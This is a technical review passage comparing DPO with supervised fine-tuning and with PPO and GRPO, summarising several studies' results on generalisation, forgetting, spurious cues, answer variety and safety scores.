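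Yin and colleagues' example also shows why any proof that SFT or DPO is better has to assume something about the answers nobody judged. Suppose the chosen answer, A, is worth 1 and the rejected answer is worth 0. SFT always writes A and scores 1. The DPO policy that writes the unjudged answer 80% of the time and A otherwise scores 1.8 if the unjudged answer is worth 2, and 0.2 if it is worth 0. The training data are identical in the two cases, so they can't determine which method is better.

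## Experiments comparing DPO with supervised fine-tuning

When DPO and SFT start from the same model and use the same preference pairs, with SFT training only on the chosen answers, any difference between the results comes from the rejected answers and the loss that uses them. Experiments close to this design have given conflicting results. DPO did better than SFT with an unfamiliar answer format, but worse in several tests on programming and product recommendation.

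### Unfamiliar answer formats

*Metis-SPECS* provides the most direct evidence that DPO generalises better than SFT. It studies the "cold start", a short round of training that many developers run before reinforcement learning to teach a model how to lay out its reasoning. Developers usually use SFT for this. The experiments trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes both images and text.

The training instructions required the model to put its reasoning between "think" tags and its answer between "answer" tags. The in-distribution test kept these instructions. The out-of-distribution test changed only the tag names, to "cot" (for "chain of thought") and "response", to check whether the model was following the formatting instructions or using the old tags out of habit.

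With equal numbers of examples, SFT learned the trained format fastest. DPO improved more slowly at first but did better with the new tags, and its lead on a combined measure of generalisation grew during training. DPO with an added SFT loss on the chosen answers did best on that measure. *Metis-SPECS* plots these results but does not tabulate the values.

Both answers in each of the method's pairs reach the correct result, so the pairs teach format but not which result is right. The chosen answers came from a copy of the model briefly trained with GRPO, and Gemini 2.5 Flash removed those whose reasoning did not match their final answer. The rejected answers broke the required format. If one followed the format, the software altered the answer to break it, for example by deleting the tags.

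The prompt specified the new format, so the result suggests only that DPO interferes less than SFT with a model's ability to follow a new formatting instruction.

The reason for the difference is also unclear. Every training prompt asked for the same tags, so the pairs fit the rule "use the tags in the prompt" and the rule "always use these tags" equally well. The DPO model may have learned the first rule. It may also have changed less than the SFT model and so kept more of an ability it already had.

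### The Generalization Factor

The combined measure is the Generalization Factor, which *Metis-SPECS* introduces. It starts from two gains over the untrained model, G_in on the in-distribution test and G_out on the out-of-distribution test, and combines them as

factor = (1 + w²) × G_in × G_out / (w² × G_in + G_out)

The weight w is normally 2, which makes the out-of-distribution gain count for more. (The paper writes it as β, but it has nothing to do with the β in DPO.) The formula is a weighted harmonic mean, so a small gain on either test pulls the result down, as three invented models show:

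| Model | In-distribution gain | Out-of-distribution gain | Simple average | Factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| C | 0.02 | −0.10 | −0.04 | 0.50 |

Model A resembles a model that has memorised one format, and its factor is well below B's. Model C has the highest factor even though it barely improved on one test and got worse on the other. This is a flaw in the formula, and it occurs because the numerator and denominator are both negative. The factor is only safe to use when both gains are positive, and it is best read alongside the two scores used to calculate it.

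*Metis-SPECS* also reports that cold starts with a higher factor led to better results after reinforcement learning. That comparison covers only three training methods, which is too few to establish a relationship.

### Gains after reinforcement learning

The best-known figures from *Metis-SPECS* are improvements of 4.1 points on MEGA-Bench, a broad test of tasks with images, and 12.2 points on MathVista, a test of visual mathematics. They compare the original model with the product of the whole pipeline, which ends in a long round of GRPO. Most of the improvement also appears without any cold start:

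| Training | MEGA-Bench | MathVista | Average of five benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 35.07 | 63.70 | 43.31 |
| GRPO only | 37.96 | 72.90 | 47.87 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 37.52 | 74.10 | 47.65 |
| DPO with SFT loss, then GRPO | 39.17 | 75.90 | 50.02 |

The last two rows compare DPO with SFT. The DPO cold start finished 1.8 points ahead on MathVista and 2.4 points ahead on average. This is a useful gain, but the DPO cold start gave the SFT loss the same weight as the DPO loss, so the comparison doesn't show what DPO would have achieved alone. The methods had equal data, but in a timed comparison DPO needed 2.2 times as many arithmetic operations as SFT, although it took only 6% longer to run.

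*Metis-SPECS* suggests that DPO leaves the model with more varied answers, which gives reinforcement learning more to choose from. It measures variety by counting the tokens that make up the top 95% of the probability at each step. On the largest sample, the average was 1.96 after the DPO cold start, 1.93 after SFT and 1.92 for the original model. These differences are too small to explain much by themselves.

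Another experiment compared training on pairs that differed only in format with training on pairs that also differed in whether the answer was correct. Before GRPO, models trained on the mixed pairs averaged 47.67 and those trained on the format-only pairs averaged 47.27. The format-only models were ahead only after reinforcement learning with GRPO, by 50.02 to 48.68.

### Why a contrast might generalise

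DPO may outperform SFT because SFT raises the probability of everything in the chosen answer, including incidental wording. DPO subtracts the rejected answer's gradient from the chosen answer's, which partly cancels the gradient from features the two answers share.

Suppose the prompt is "What is 7 + 5?", the chosen answer is "Well, it is 12, friend" and the rejected answer is "Well, it is 13, friend". A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. SFT raises the logit of each token in the chosen answer by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. If "Well" has a probability of 0.1 and "12" has a probability of 0.9, SFT raises the logit of the chatty opening "Well" nine times as much as that of the correct answer "12".

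| Text | SFT on the chosen answer | DPO on the pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Well, it is" | Raises every token | No effect |
| "12" or "13" | Raises "12" | Raises "12" and lowers "13" equally |
| "friend" | Raises it after "12" | Raises it after "12" and lowers it after "13" |

In DPO, the two answers' gradients for "Well, it is" cancel exactly because these tokens follow the same text in both. At the number, the gradient is β times the pair's gradient weight for the logit of "12", the negative of that for the logit of "13", and 0 for every other token. The word "friend" follows different text in each answer, so its gradients cancel only to the extent that the network processes the two contexts similarly.

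This follows from the algebra, but real answers often diverge within a few words, and after that the cancellation is only partial. The claim that this cancellation explains the results with new tags is a conjecture, because *Metis-SPECS* tracked the implicit rewards of whole answers and not the changes to individual tokens.

One of the paper's own results also fits the explanation poorly. Adding an SFT loss to DPO restores the pressure to raise the probability of every token in the chosen answer, including incidental ones. If that pressure were the main reason SFT generalised badly, the combination should have done worse than DPO alone, but it did better. The SFT loss may have helped in another way, since the implicit reward of the chosen answer rose during training when it was added, whereas under DPO alone the implicit rewards of both the chosen and rejected answers fell.

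*RL's Razor* (2025) tested more directly whether negative examples matter, using a different outcome. It measured forgetting, the loss of old abilities while a model learns a new task. Its four methods separate the use of negative examples from the use of on-policy data:

| Source of answers | Without negative examples | With negative examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model in training | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
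| A stored dataset | SFT | SimPO |

SimPO is a relative of DPO that has no reference model and scores an answer by the average log-probability of its tokens. It behaved much like SFT, while 1–0 Reinforce behaved much like GRPO. The two on-policy methods, 1–0 Reinforce and GRPO, matched the other two on the new task with a much smaller KL divergence from the original model. According to Lambert, this divergence accounted for about 96% of the variation in forgetting, and negative examples had no discernible effect.

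The result is evidence against any general claim that contrasting positive and negative examples preserves a model's existing knowledge. It is weaker evidence about DPO itself, because DPO, unlike SimPO, uses a reference model. SimPO's negative examples also came from an outside model, so they may not have been mistakes the trained model was likely to make.

### Learning from wrong solutions

In an earlier study, *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) used a model's own mistakes. They had GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new maths problems with solutions, trained 7-billion-parameter models on these with SFT, then sampled incorrect solutions from the trained models.

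Setlur and colleagues wanted to address the problem that a solution can contain a bad step and still reach the right answer. In one example, Betty is saving for a wallet that costs $100. The model doubles the price to $200 for no reason, halves a number a line later, and correctly concludes that she needs $5 more. A program that checks only the final answer accepts this solution, and SFT then trains the model on the useless step along with the rest. When Setlur and colleagues inserted such steps into correct solutions, SFT on those solutions produced a worse model than the one that had written them.

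Ordinary DPO, with a correct solution as the chosen answer and an incorrect one as the rejected answer, did not improve on the SFT model, and tuning β did not fully prevent performance from falling. Comparing whole solutions is crude because DPO trains the model towards any bad steps in the correct solution and away from any good steps in the incorrect one.

The version that worked, per-step DPO, looks for the point where a solution goes wrong:

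1. The SFT model writes several incorrect solutions to a problem.
2. From each step of each solution, the model writes a number of continuations, and a program checks how often they reach the right answer.
3. The software cuts the solution off after the first step from which the model has the least chance of recovering.
4. DPO trains on pairs in which a full correct solution is the chosen answer and the cut-off solution is the rejected one.

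Per-step DPO performed as well as SFT would have with eight times as many synthetic problems. SFT on correct solutions written by the model itself was equivalent to doubling the number of problems. Per-step DPO raised accuracy by more than 6% when it started from the model that had learned the inserted bad steps. The factor of eight refers to the number of problems, not the amount of computation, and per-step DPO uses a great deal of computation on continuations. The training problems were also modelled on those in the two test benchmarks, so the gain is mainly on new problems similar to the ones used in training.

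A smaller experiment illustrates the "unlearning" of a bad habit. The model was given a star-shaped graph and had to write out the path from the centre to the end of one arm. Only the first node after the centre requires planning, since the rest can be copied from the graph. With SFT, the model memorised that node for the training graphs and failed on new ones. Per-step training with fresh samples from the current model sharply reduced the error on new graphs, but only if it began before SFT had over-trained the model. After that point, it did no better than more SFT, because the memorised choices already succeeded on the training graphs and could no longer be identified as mistakes.

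These experiments used models that are now old, and ordinary pairing sometimes helps. Lee and colleagues improved a stronger model's maths using pairs of whole correct and incorrect solutions. The lasting finding from the 2024 work is that the same mistakes can help or fail to help, depending on how the pairs isolate them.

### When the contrast is itself misleading

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation* that DPO can strengthen misleading cues. Their models read a list of things a user has bought, watched or visited and generate the next recommendation. The chosen answer is an item the user later picked, and the rejected answer is one drawn at random.

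Drawing the rejected answers at random makes popularity a strong cue. If every item is equally likely to be drawn, an item that 1,000 people picked will appear 1,000 times as often among the chosen answers as an item that one person picked, but no more often among the rejected answers. DPO can therefore reduce its loss by making the model recommend popular items. After DPO, the models recommended the most popular groups of items more often and the least popular groups less often.

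Zhao and colleagues give a short proof for a simplified model in which a single number, w, measures how much a cue adds to an answer's log-probability. The gradient of the DPO loss with respect to w is

−average of [ β × gradient weight × (cue in chosen answer − cue in rejected answer) ]

If the cue is more common in the chosen answers, the derivative of the loss with respect to w is negative, so training increases w. The paper also derives an upper limit on the error after a shift, which is proportional to w and to how much the distribution of the cue has changed. The argument is sound at the start of training, when every pair has the same gradient weight. It is less secure later, because pairs in which the cue points the wrong way then get larger gradient weights and act to reduce w. For an imperfect cue, w may therefore level off, whereas the proof assumes that it grows throughout training.

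The best comparison in their results is between BIGRec, a recommender trained with SFT, and DMPO, a version of DPO designed for several rejected items. DMPO had only one rejected item per example here, which makes it nearly the same as ordinary DPO. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the right item was among the model's top ten:

| Test | SFT (BIGRec) | DPO (DMPO) |
| --- | --- | --- |
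| Films, in-distribution | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Films, later period | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Books, in-distribution | 1.64 | 1.61 |
| Books, simulated full exposure | 0.53 | 0.19 |

In the last test, the researchers filled in missing ratings to simulate users who had seen every book. DPO and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) performed almost equally well on familiar data, but DPO did worse when the data shifted. The exception was on the later films, where ordinary DPO was slightly ahead of SFT when the test counted the top 20 items instead of the top ten. All the percentages are tiny, so the differences come from only a few correct recommendations.

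The proposed remedy, CausalDPO, sorts the training examples into clusters that may reflect different conditions, such as seasons or levels of popularity. It then adds a penalty when the model's outputs differ between clusters. Its top-ten scores on the shifted tests were 0.61 for films and 0.64 for books, better than those of either method in the table.

### What separates the two answers

The results from recommendation and from answer formats fit together if the outcome depends on what separates the chosen answers from the rejected ones. Pan and colleagues' formula for the policy that minimises the DPO loss makes this concrete. Suppose that a useless cue appears in half of the reference model's answers, that nothing else distinguishes the answers, and that β is 1:

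| Cue in chosen answers | Cue in rejected answers | Rate after SFT | Rate after DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| 60% | 40% | 60% | 69% |

When the cue is equally common in the chosen and rejected answers, SFT still trains the model to reproduce it, but DPO does not. When the cue is more common in the chosen answers, DPO strengthens it more than SFT does. With β at 0.1, the 69% would become 99.97% at DPO's optimum, although real training usually stops long before that point.

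In *Metis-SPECS*, the researchers controlled how the preferred and rejected answers differed by giving both correct results and breaking the format of one. Setlur and colleagues' per-step method also controls this difference, by cutting a solution off at the mistake. In recommendation data, using random items as the rejected answers leaves the difference to chance, and the preferred and rejected items end up differing in popularity.

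Zhao and colleagues also tested SPRec, a method that uses the SFT model's own recommendations as the rejected items. Since that model already tends to recommend popular items, the chosen and rejected items should differ less in popularity. SPRec did better than DMPO on all three shifted datasets. It also beat SFT on restaurant and business reviews with a balanced mix of popular and obscure places, scoring 1.02% against 0.77%, and narrowly on films, but not on books. These results fit the explanation, but SPRec also alternates between SFT and DPO, which may have contributed to them.

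### Preferences between programs

Yin and colleagues, whose three-answer example showed that DPO's loss can ignore an unjudged answer, also ran one of the broadest matched comparisons. They built preference pairs for several qualities of computer code and trained six models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters. SFT used the chosen programs, and DPO used the same programs with their rejected partners. The table averages the results over the six models:

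| Measure | Before | SFT | DPO | SFT, then DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 12.3% | 16.9% | 14.0% | 16.0% |
| Correct, no signs of poor structure | 10.8% | 14.5% | 11.5% | 13.6% |
| Correct and more efficient than a baseline | 10.5% | 12.8% | 10.9% | 12.5% |
| Correct and simpler than a baseline | 4.8% | 15.1% | 9.3% | 14.1% |
| Secure | 73.0% | 86.8% | 74.6% | 87.0% |

The first four rows give the share of 500 test problems for which at least one of five attempts qualified. SFT produced more correct programs than DPO with each of the six models.

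The security result is the most relevant to generalisation, because the training and test tasks came from different sources. Yin and colleagues trained on solutions to programming puzzles, some with vulnerabilities they had inserted, and tested on a separate security benchmark. SFT, which imitates good answers, improved security by almost 14 points, while DPO, which contrasts good answers with bad ones, improved it by less than two.

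This may be because many of the chosen programs came from human programmers or from models with 32 to 34 billion parameters, so the much smaller models being trained could learn a lot by imitating them. DPO is most likely to beat SFT when the chosen answers are no better than the model's own, as in Geng and colleagues' experiments on delta learning.

Yin and colleagues had predicted that SFT would be enough for tasks where a program can be shown to be correct, and that DPO after SFT would help where a better solution might always exist. The evidence for the second prediction is mixed. SFT followed by DPO gave the best efficiency score for four of the six models, but its average score was slightly lower than that of SFT alone. Adding DPO made correct programs slightly less common, but it raised the share of them that were more efficient than the baseline from 83.6% to 86.2%.

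### Small models and fixed budgets

Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, found little difference between SFT, DPO and the two combined when training the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. The main task was to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. SFT reached an accuracy of 89.87%, DPO alone 89.46%, and SFT followed by DPO 90.05%. They ran each version once and treated the differences as descriptive.

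The near-tie is expected from the two loss functions. The task has only two possible answers, so the chosen answer is the correct label and the rejected answer is the other one. If their logits are z_c and z_r, the SFT loss is −log σ(z_c − z_r). The DPO loss that Feng and Yang give leaves out the reference model, and for this task it becomes −log σ(β(z_c − z_r)), which differs from the SFT loss only in the factor β. The experiment can't test the proposed advantages of contrasting chosen and rejected answers, because the two answers have no shared wording to cancel and there is no third answer to gain probability.

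The other task was to continue Shakespeare's sonnets. SFT scored about 42 for overlap with the original text, and DPO improved this by 0.19 points in one version and 0.28 in another. Scores from repeated sampling of the same SFT model varied by about 0.28 points, so these gains could be noise. A third version, with 325 pairs made from only 65 prompts, brought no gain.

In a much larger comparison, *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) tested how best to divide a fixed number of training examples between SFT and DPO. They carried out more than 1,000 training runs on summarisation, helpfulness, instruction-following and school maths, counting each preference pair or SFT example as one example. SFT alone did best with fewer than 1,000 examples, but with more, SFT followed by DPO did best, often with most of the examples going to DPO. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples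 with a quarter used for SFT did about as well as 20,000 with three-quarters used for SFT.

With the same number of examples, DPO processes more text than supervised fine-tuning because each preference pair contains two answers. But DPO data can be cheaper to label. When Raghavendra and colleagues used GPT-4o to make their maths data, a preference label cost about $0.0011 and a written solution about $0.0023. They tested models on the same skills as the training data, so their results show how efficiently models learn a task and do not measure transfer to a different one.

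DPO without SFT did poorly, especially in maths. The base models often answered a problem with a single word or phrase, even when told to reason step by step. After DPO on 10,000 pairs, Llama-3.1-8B reasoned in steps more often but still did not learn the exact format. Spending less than a tenth of the budget on SFT before DPO fixed this and improved maths scores by 15 to 20%. Lowering β also helped slightly, which suggests the pull towards the reference model was part of the problem.

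This result differs from that of *Metis-SPECS*, where DPO taught a format and generalised better than SFT, because the models had different starting points. The model in *Metis-SPECS* had already been through instruction training and used the required format in 42% of its answers before the cold start, so DPO only had to make an existing behaviour more common. The base models in the maths experiments rarely showed the target behaviour, so SFT had to introduce it before DPO could help.

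## Experiments comparing DPO with reinforcement learning

Well-tuned PPO, a reinforcement learning method, usually outperforms DPO on the kind of data used in training. Results on new domains are closer, and which method looks better often depends on whether researchers compare generalisation gaps or target scores.

### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues began by testing how well DPO and PPO optimise the same objective. They trained GPT-2-large, which has under a billion parameters, to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier provided the true reward. They ran each method with several settings and, every 100 training steps, measured the average reward and the KL divergence from the reference model. Plotting reward against KL divergence gives a frontier, which is the highest reward a method achieves at each level of divergence. DPO achieved a higher reward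 than PPO at every level.

DPO even beat a version of PPO that used the classifier itself as its reward. That version had better information than DPO, which was trained only on which of two reviews the classifier scored higher. PPO therefore probably did worse because of poor optimisation, not because its reward lacked information.

In the next experiment, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, summarised Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared each summary with one that a person had written. The results depended on the sampling temperature, which sets how random the choice of each token is. At temperature 0, where the model always takes the most probable token, DPO won 61% of comparisons and PPO won 57%. At high temperatures, PPO's win rate could fall to that of the base GPT-J model, while DPO's was much steadier.

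To test transfer, Rafailov and colleagues gave the same two models news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail:

| Test | DPO | PPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reddit posts, temperature 0 | 61% | 57% |
| News articles, temperature 0 | 36% | 26% |
| News articles, temperature 0.25 | 31% | 23% |

At temperature 0, DPO's lead over PPO grew from 4 points on Reddit posts to 10 on news. Rafailov and colleagues called this initial evidence that DPO can generalise "similarly well" to PPO, even though PPO had also trained on extra unlabelled Reddit prompts. The news test had no SFT baseline, so it doesn't show how much of DPO's 36% win rate came from preference training.

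The choice of judge and the judge's instructions also matter more than the table suggests. On Reddit posts, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred DPO's 54% of the time when told to look for a concise summary, but only 47% of the time when told nothing about length. The team used the concise-summary prompt for its main results because it matched people's choices better.

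The dialogue experiment had no useful PPO baseline, because the publicly available PPO model that was tested did no better than the base model. DPO was instead compared with a substitute for PPO, in which a reward model picked the best of 128 answers. DPO did about as well as this substitute, but that is weak evidence of how it compares with PPO itself.

### The same transfer with newer models

Karouzos and colleagues repeated the Reddit-to-news test with Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, starting from the pretrained base models. They compared SFT with DPO, PPO, GRPO and two methods related to DPO. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) trains on individual answers labelled desirable or undesirable. Odds-ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) adds a preference term to the SFT loss and needs no reference model. GPT-5-nano judged each summary against the human-written one.

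The table gives win rates for models that trained only on Reddit data:

| Training | Llama, Reddit | Llama, news | Llama, gap | OLMo, Reddit | OLMo, news | OLMo, gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 44.97 | 15.96 | 29.01 | 41.78 | 39.14 | 2.64 |
| SFT | 59.57 | 36.07 | 23.50 | 43.09 | 39.04 | 4.05 |
| DPO without SFT | 85.17 | 38.29 | 46.88 | 41.10 | 40.10 | 1.00 |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.87 | 58.09 | 31.78 | 40.74 | 41.70 | −0.96 |
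| SFT, then PPO | 44.30 | 59.69 | −15.39 | 48.21 | 41.70 | 6.51 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.57 | 58.78 | 3.79 | 51.10 | 42.80 | 8.30 |

DPO generalises far worse than reinforcement learning on Llama when judged by the generalisation gap. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that offline methods, which train on a stored dataset, are brittle when the domain changes. They attribute this to DPO training repeatedly on the same Reddit preferences, so that each step strengthens whatever distinguishes the chosen answers in that set. PPO and GRPO instead train on answers that change with the policy.

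The scores on the target data, news articles, lead to a different conclusion. DPO, PPO and GRPO scored within 1.6 points of one another with Llama and within 1.1 points with OLMo. DPO's gap with Llama is large because it scored 27 points higher than GRPO on Reddit posts, not because it did worse on news. PPO's negative gap is not a good result, since its win rate on Reddit posts fell 15 points below that of the SFT model it started from. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this drop partly to forgetting caused by unstable training.

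All three methods raised Llama's score on news by about 22 points over SFT, so at least some of what it learned from the preferences transferred. Without the SFT stage, DPO scored almost as well on Reddit posts but only 38.29% on news, barely more than SFT alone. After SFT, the other offline methods transferred less well than DPO, with KTO scoring 51.10% on news and ORPO 35.30%.

The OLMo results show that a small gap does not necessarily mean good generalisation. DPO after SFT had almost no gap, but it also slightly lowered the Reddit win rate, so there was no improvement to transfer to news.

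### When SFT includes the new domain

Developers often have text from the domain they care about but no preference labels for it. Karouzos and colleagues therefore varied the data for SFT, using summaries of Reddit posts, news articles or both, while all the preference pairs still came from Reddit. These are the win rates on news articles:

| SFT data | Llama, DPO | Llama, PPO | Llama, GRPO | OLMo, DPO | OLMo, PPO | OLMo, GRPO |
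| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reddit | 58.09 | 59.69 | 58.78 | 41.70 | 41.70 | 42.80 |
| Reddit and news | 68.50 | 58.10 | 60.74 | 66.90 | 42.92 | 55.87 |
| News | 56.82 | 60.14 | 63.09 | 60.40 | 43.00 | 52.14 |

When SFT covered both domains, DPO did best with both models, beating GRPO by about 8 points with Llama and 11 with OLMo. When SFT covered only news, DPO came last with Llama and first with OLMo. The results in the table do not support a general claim that reinforcement learning transfers better to a new domain. They also show that the SFT data can matter more than the preference method, as Karouzos and colleagues emphasise.

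DPO's success after mixed SFT makes sense because DPO shifts probability among the answers that SFT has made likely, which here include competent news summaries. This doesn't explain why Llama did worse after SFT on news alone. Part of the reason may be that the model had never learned to summarise Reddit posts before it was trained with DPO on comparisons of Reddit summaries. Adding Reddit SFT between the news SFT and DPO raised the news score from 56.82% to 65.56%.

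### Smaller shifts in questions and a shift in harms

In the study's second shift, from engineering to cooking questions, the generalisation gap almost disappeared. With Llama, DPO after SFT won 60.73% of comparisons on engineering questions, slightly less than on cooking questions. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the qualities that make an answer helpful carry over between forums more easily than the style of a news summary does.

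Another explanation is that the training had little effect. Llama won 61.37% of comparisons on cooking questions before any fine-tuning, and its scores after SFT, DPO, PPO and GRPO were all between 58% and 62%. On engineering questions, DPO changed the SFT model's win rate by no more than 0.01 points. SFT raised OLMo's cooking score from 57.34% to 64.35%, but each of the three preference methods then lowered it to about 58%. If preference training brings no gain on its own domain, the test can't show whether such gains transfer to other domains.

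The automated judge adds further doubt. Karouzos and colleagues asked three people to compare the answers to 60 questions in each domain. The judge's choices matched theirs 62% to 80% of the time, while the people agreed with one another 69% to 77% of the time. The judge was therefore about as reliable as another person, but a difference of two or three points between methods is small relative to this level of disagreement. Under the stricter judge, which penalised engineering-style answers to cooking questions, the DPO and SFT models scored within 0.6 points of each other.

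The third shift concerns safety. The models trained on preferences between answers to requests about cybercrime and were then tested on requests about violence and physical harm. The score is the share of answers that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag as unsafe. Before this training, the OLMo model scored 48.22% on the new requests. DPO without SFT raised this to 58.12% and KTO without SFT to 76.49%, while GRPO after SFT ended at about 47%. Preference training on one kind of harm evidently can make answers about another kind safer, but these runs differ in whether SFT came first, so they don't isolate the effect of the preference method.

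### Pseudo-labelling and the loss of variety

The largest gains came from pseudo-labelling, which creates preference data for the new domain. Karouzos and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to answer unlabelled prompts. They marked the model's answer as chosen and the dataset's original answer as rejected, so nobody had to judge any pairs.

This changes both the domain and the quality of the answers. To separate the two, they also applied pseudo-labelling to Reddit posts. In the table, the DPO models trained with SFT and then DPO on the same kind of data, and the scores are Llama's win rates on news:

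| Training data | SFT | DPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original Reddit data | 36.07 | 58.09 |
| Reddit posts, answers from the larger model | 44.15 | 62.88 |
| News articles, answers from the larger model | 83.37 | 78.50 |

Better answers raised the DPO model's score by 4.79 points, and taking those answers from the target domain raised it by another 15.62. The amount of data had little effect, since DPO still scored 77.08% with a tenth of the news pairs. With good examples from the target domain, however, DPO no longer outperformed SFT. GRPO also scored below SFT, at 80.19%, and PPO scored well below it, at 61.42%.

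The win rate does not reflect how repetitive the summaries were. Many followed a single template, opening with "The article discusses" and then describing what the author argues or recommends. This wording appeared in about 10% of the DPO model's summaries, almost the same rate as in the larger model's, but in only 0.2% of those written by people. Each summary read well by itself, so a judge comparing one pair at a time could not notice the repetition. The test may also overstate the benefit of pseudo-labelling, because it compares the model's summaries with human-written ones, and the training pairs had marked human-written summaries as rejected.

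Karouzos and colleagues measured variety by sampling 16 summaries of each article and calculating how much their meanings differed, where 0 means they were all the same. Among models trained on Reddit data, SFT scored 0.46 and DPO 0.24. After pseudo-labelling, DPO and the other offline methods fell to 0.07 or 0.08, while PPO still scored 0.22 and GRPO 0.25. Reinforcement learning therefore has a clearer advantage in variety than in win rate, and variety matters more for creative tasks than for factual summaries.

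With pseudo-labelling, DPO also lowered OLMo's safety test score on the new kind of harm. SFT on the larger model's answers brought the score to 95.64%, but adding DPO reduced it to 63.14%. Adding KTO or ORPO instead kept it above 95%. DPO caused no such drop in Llama.

### Better-tuned PPO

By 2024 many academic projects had adopted DPO, while the best-known commercial chatbots still relied on PPO. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, asked whether earlier comparisons had used PPO badly. On introductory programming problems, their basic version of PPO damaged a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model that had already been through SFT:

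| Training | Problems solved within five attempts |
| --- | --- |
| SFT | 38.6% |
| Basic PPO | 18.0% |
| With normalised advantages | 38.1% |
| With larger batches as well | 42.3% |
| With a slowly updated reference model as well | 44.4% |

An advantage is the amount by which an answer's reward exceeds the expected reward, and normalising advantages keeps the size of the updates steady. The last change moves the reference model gradually towards the policy instead of keeping it frozen. None of these changes gives PPO more information about human preferences, but together they more than doubled the score. Either DPO or PPO can therefore score higher on this task, depending on how PPO is set up. The same changes made little difference on dialogue.

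With the improved version, PPO beat DPO on most of Xu and colleagues' tests. On Anthropic's dialogue data, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied. On CodeContest, a set of competitive programming problems, PPO solved 22.4% and the SFT model 15.2%. The DPO model solved none because it had begun to write meaningless fragments of code.

On average, DPO slightly improved the six programming models that Yin and colleagues trained, so it doesn't always ruin such models. The CodeContest result shows that a DPO run can collapse when the task is hard and the programs in the pairs weren't written by the model being trained, but it is weak evidence of how large PPO's advantage usually is.

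A broader comparison found that advantage to be small. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained the 13-billion-parameter model Tülu 2 on five preference datasets. For each dataset, DPO trained on the pairs directly, while PPO used a reward model trained on the same pairs and prompts from the same dataset. The scores average 11 benchmarks, grouped into six kinds of ability:

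| Preference dataset | DPO | PPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO in every comparison, by 0.7 points on average. Its largest average lead was 2.9 points, in programming, while DPO led by 2.5 points in truthfulness. PPO also led by 2.3 points in safety, but almost all of that lead came from the Chatbot Arena dataset, where volunteers seem to have preferred less safe answers. Training on that dataset lowered the model's safety score from 91.8 to 79.4 with PPO and to 67.3 with DPO. On the other four datasets, the two methods' safety scores differed by less than a point. PPO may have learned this harmful preference less fully than DPO did, which would be an advantage only because the labels were bad.

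The choice of data mattered much more than the choice of method. Across 14 preference datasets, DPO's average benchmark score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. The benchmarks are separate from the preference data, but Ivison and colleagues did not choose them to differ from it in a particular way, so the results measure general ability more than robustness to a defined distribution shift.

### What a better reward model adds

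The same study tested a supposed benefit of an explicit reward model, which is that developers can make it larger than the policy. Replacing a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised the policy's score on school maths problems from 53.0 to 58.0, but the policy's average over all the benchmarks rose only from 62.2 to 62.8.

The larger reward model was clearly better at picking good answers. When Ivison and colleagues sampled several answers from the SFT model and kept the one with the highest reward, the gain over ordinary sampling rose from 5.8 to 10.3 points. Little of this improvement carried over to the policy trained with PPO.

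The other supposed benefit is that reinforcement learning can train on prompts without preference labels. Adding unlabelled maths prompts improved maths performance, but adding prompts meant to improve overall performance had little or no effect. Similarly, Swamy and colleagues found that nearly tripling the number of prompts barely helped online training. Unlabelled prompts seem most useful when they closely match a known target, so they are less useful for protecting against an unexpected shift.

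### Instruction-following and safety on unfamiliar prompts

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) compared DPO and PPO on several out-of-distribution tests in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*. They started from LLaMA-7B, Meta's model from early 2023, after SFT on general instructions. They then trained it with each method on the same mixture of preferences about instructions and safety.

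The unfamiliar instructions came from AlpacaEval and from a set of harder, multi-step instructions. For safety, the team used harmful requests from two other datasets, BeaverTails and DataAdvisor. Llama-3.1-70B judged the answers. The first three rows of the table give the share of harmful requests that the model answered unsafely, so lower is better. The others give the share of answers that were at least as good as a reference answer:

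| Measure | SFT | DPO | PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe, in-distribution | 19.5% | 1.5% | 5.2% |
| Unsafe, BeaverTails | 58.1% | 11.0% | 17.9% |
| Unsafe, DataAdvisor | 91.3% | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| Factuality, in-distribution | 74.0% | 76.5% | 77.6% |
| Factuality, AlpacaEval | 60.5% | 66.2% | 58.9% |
| Factuality, multi-step instructions | 75.8% | 85.0% | 75.4% |
| Conciseness, AlpacaEval | 48.7% | 25.6% | 56.1% |

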